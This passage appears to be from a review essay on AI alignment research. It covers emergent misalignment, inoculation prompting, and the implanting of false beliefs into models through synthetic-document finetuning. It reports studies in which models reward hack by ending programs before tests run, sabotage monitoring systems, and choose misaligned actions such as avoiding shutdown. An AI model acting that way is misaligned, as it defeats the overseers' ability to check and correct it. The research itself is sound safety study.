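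On this view, a training example is evidence about who is speaking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before training the model gives a 98% probability to a careful Assistant and 2% to a malicious one. The careful Assistant inserts a security hole unasked once in 1,000 times, and the malicious one does so half the time. After one example with an unrequested hole, the odds of malicious to careful are 0.02 × 0.5 to 0.98 × 0.001, so the probability of the malicious Assistant rises to 91%. Malicious people also do other harmful things, so the model becomes harmful on other topics. If the user had asked for faulty code, both characters would have written it equally often, and the probability would have stayed at 2%. Researchers have found that adding such a request to the training prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting, largely prevents emergent misalignment.

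Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from interpretability. Narrow training that makes GPT-4o misaligned also strengthens a feature of its activations that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another direction in activation space separates the Assistant from other characters. It already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. They add that current tools may find reused features more easily than new ones, which would bias this evidence towards their view.

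### Dispositions that no character explains

The opposing view is that training can create aims that don't belong to any character in the pretraining text. Reinforcement learning has taught networks that started with random parameters to play chess and Go better than any human, and those networks had no characters to draw on. Training might also be able to create goal-directed behaviour in a language model without drawing on a character.

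Marks and colleagues describe two ways a model could have aims that belong to none of its characters. In the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model has aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. In the milder "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that switches between characters. A system rewarded for holding users' attention might learn to change character whenever a user gets bored, and so pursue attention even though none of its characters has that aim. The "operating system" view is at the other extreme, with the model only running the simulation and every aim belonging to a character. They are unsure which view is right, and they expect that much more post-training could leave more room for aims outside any character.

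In one of their experiments, a user's message says that a coin toss will decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one that it strongly dislikes, such as planning to poison a city's water. The text stops just before the result, and the model continues the user's sentence. In one example, it wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 variants, whereas the base model typically gave each result about 50% of the time.

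The base model's even split rules out the explanation that stories in general tend to avoid poisonings, so post-training must have changed predictions even in text that the Assistant doesn't speak. But supporters of the shoggoth view can say the model itself has taken on preferences, and supporters of the operating-system view can say the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes. Features that exist only after post-training are also ambiguous evidence. One study that Marks and colleagues cite put them at under 1% of the total, and they often concern refusals or the chat format, but a new aim might not need many.

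### How deep an implanted belief goes

Facts are useful for testing methods before applying them to values, because researchers can implant a false fact and know that the model did not believe it before. Here, "believing" a fact means only behaving as though it were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measure the depth of a belief by whether the model uses it in related tasks, whether it survives challenges, and whether the model's activations for it resemble those for true statements.

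Researchers used synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to implant 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. The models kept most of their implanted beliefs when told that they had been fine-tuned on something false, or when a second model argued against those beliefs for four turns. Beliefs that came only from a prompt also affected related tasks, but the models abandoned them much more often when challenged.

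Facts that contradict basic knowledge were fragile even after SDF. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. In a stricter test on activations, a classifier could tell most of the implanted falsehoods from truths. It failed only on the most plausible ones: all the facts about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about events shortly before then. Slocum and colleagues did not test normative beliefs, such as that lying is wrong.

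Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make beliefs given in a prompt as strong as trained ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each with its fact in a special tag at the start, to make the model believe whatever the tag contained. Their belief rate is the share of answers that rely on the fact without mentioning the tag. On simple questions about new facts, this rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Under pushback, the beliefs were still weaker than those from ordinary synthetic document finetuning (SDF).

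Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to penalise the model for naming the tag as its source. The belief rate rose further but became harder to interpret, because the reward used almost the same measure. The model may believe the fact more firmly, or it may just have learned not to say where the fact came from. They raise this objection themselves, and it applies at least as strongly to values. If a developer rewards a model for sounding honest under questioning, the developer can no longer use the same questions to test whether it is honest.

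### Beliefs that pass the tests but fail in later training

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an implanted belief that passed such tests but did not have the effect a real belief should. The experiment involved reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to reward hack can become more broadly misaligned. Inoculation prompting prevents this by telling the model during training that the hacks are acceptable. Jose and Stastny tested whether a belief implanted before that training would give the same protection.

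Researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that describe reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws in tests. After this training, the model described reward hacking favorably, applied this view in related tasks and defended it in debate. The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. If the belief had worked like an inoculation prompt, the model should have learned to cheat without becoming worse in other ways.

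The model trained on the documents ended up more misaligned than models trained without them. On a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, while five runs without the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. Adding an inoculation prompt during training still reduced misalignment. The documents had already made the model somewhat more willing to sabotage a monitoring system before reinforcement learning, but the result held when the sabotage test was excluded.

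A second set of documents had the intended effect. These described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link that the original model did not make. After the documents and the same reinforcement learning, the model gave moral reasons based on consequences much more often. Neither step had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF at this scale can add a new association but can't reliably override an old one. They tested only one model and one training environment. Their documents about reward hacking totaled 200 million tokens, compared with hundreds of billions or trillions in pretraining, and a larger or better set might do more.

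Two other 2026 studies they discuss fit this pattern. Li, Wichers and colleagues used documents to link unrelated traits, such as a taste for certain cheeses and pro-American values. Training on one trait then brought out the other. Korbak, Raymond and colleagues at OpenAI added documents about aligned behaviour late in pretraining. Scores rose on tests that resembled the documents, but the gains disappeared in more realistic tests or after training for reasoning.

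### Changing what pretraining text says about AI

If post-training selects a character, it should matter what text the base model learned its characters from. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens each. One learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

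In each test question, an AI assistant could take an aligned action or a misaligned one that would bring it some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not those in the other. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action, as a percentage.

| Pretraining text | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
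|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Without most discussion of AI | 31 | 22 |
| With added misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| With added aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

A model that picks at random scores 50%, so none of the four models shows a clear preference for misaligned actions. Ordinary writing about AI seems to weaken a preference for the aligned action, and stories of well-behaved AI greatly strengthen it. The stories of misaligned AI had no effect beyond the situations they described.

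All four models then went through the same post-training (SFT and DPO). With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the first set of questions, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with added text about aligned AI. The 25-point gap must therefore come from pretraining. The model pretrained with added text about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, which we would not expect if models simply imitated their pretraining data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

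By the criteria for acquiring a value, the aligned model does well on unfamiliar situations. But both sets of questions came from writing about AI safety and had the same two-option form, so the model may have learned to recognise the answer that writers on AI safety would approve of. The model also didn't have to give up a reward or a completed task to choose the aligned action.

### Results that would favour each view

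Tice and colleagues' result fits the persona selection model well, since the same post-training produced different assistants from different sets of characters. The failure in *Shallow Beliefs* fits it less well. If training examples are evidence about the speaker, documents that excuse reward hacking should have weakened the inference from cheating to malice, as the inoculation prompt did. Supporters of the model can reply that the older association was too strong, but they would need to say in advance how many documents would overcome it.

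A fairer test of the base model would be to give it a few ordinary conversations with the Assistant, without any description of its values, and then try it in situations those conversations don't cover. If it made the same choices as the trained model, the character alone could explain them. The coin-toss test could use the same method. After reading conversations in which the Assistant turns down harmful tasks, the base model might begin to predict convenient coin tosses, which would support the idea of leakage. If it stayed at 50% however well it imitated the Assistant, the trained model's bias would be better evidence that post-training had added a preference outside the character.

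Teaching a model an odd preference, such as one for plans with a prime number of steps, would further help distinguish the views. Few characters in books have this preference, and it suggests no familiar type of person, so the persona selection model implies that it should be harder to teach than kindness and should spread less to new situations. If it spread just as easily from the same number of examples, training would be doing more than choosing a character. The model that learned to like cats from lists of numbers is already some evidence of this, since a reader could not guess from those numbers what sort of person wrote them. But a liking for cats is common in ordinary text, so only the way the model acquired it is hard to explain as character selection.
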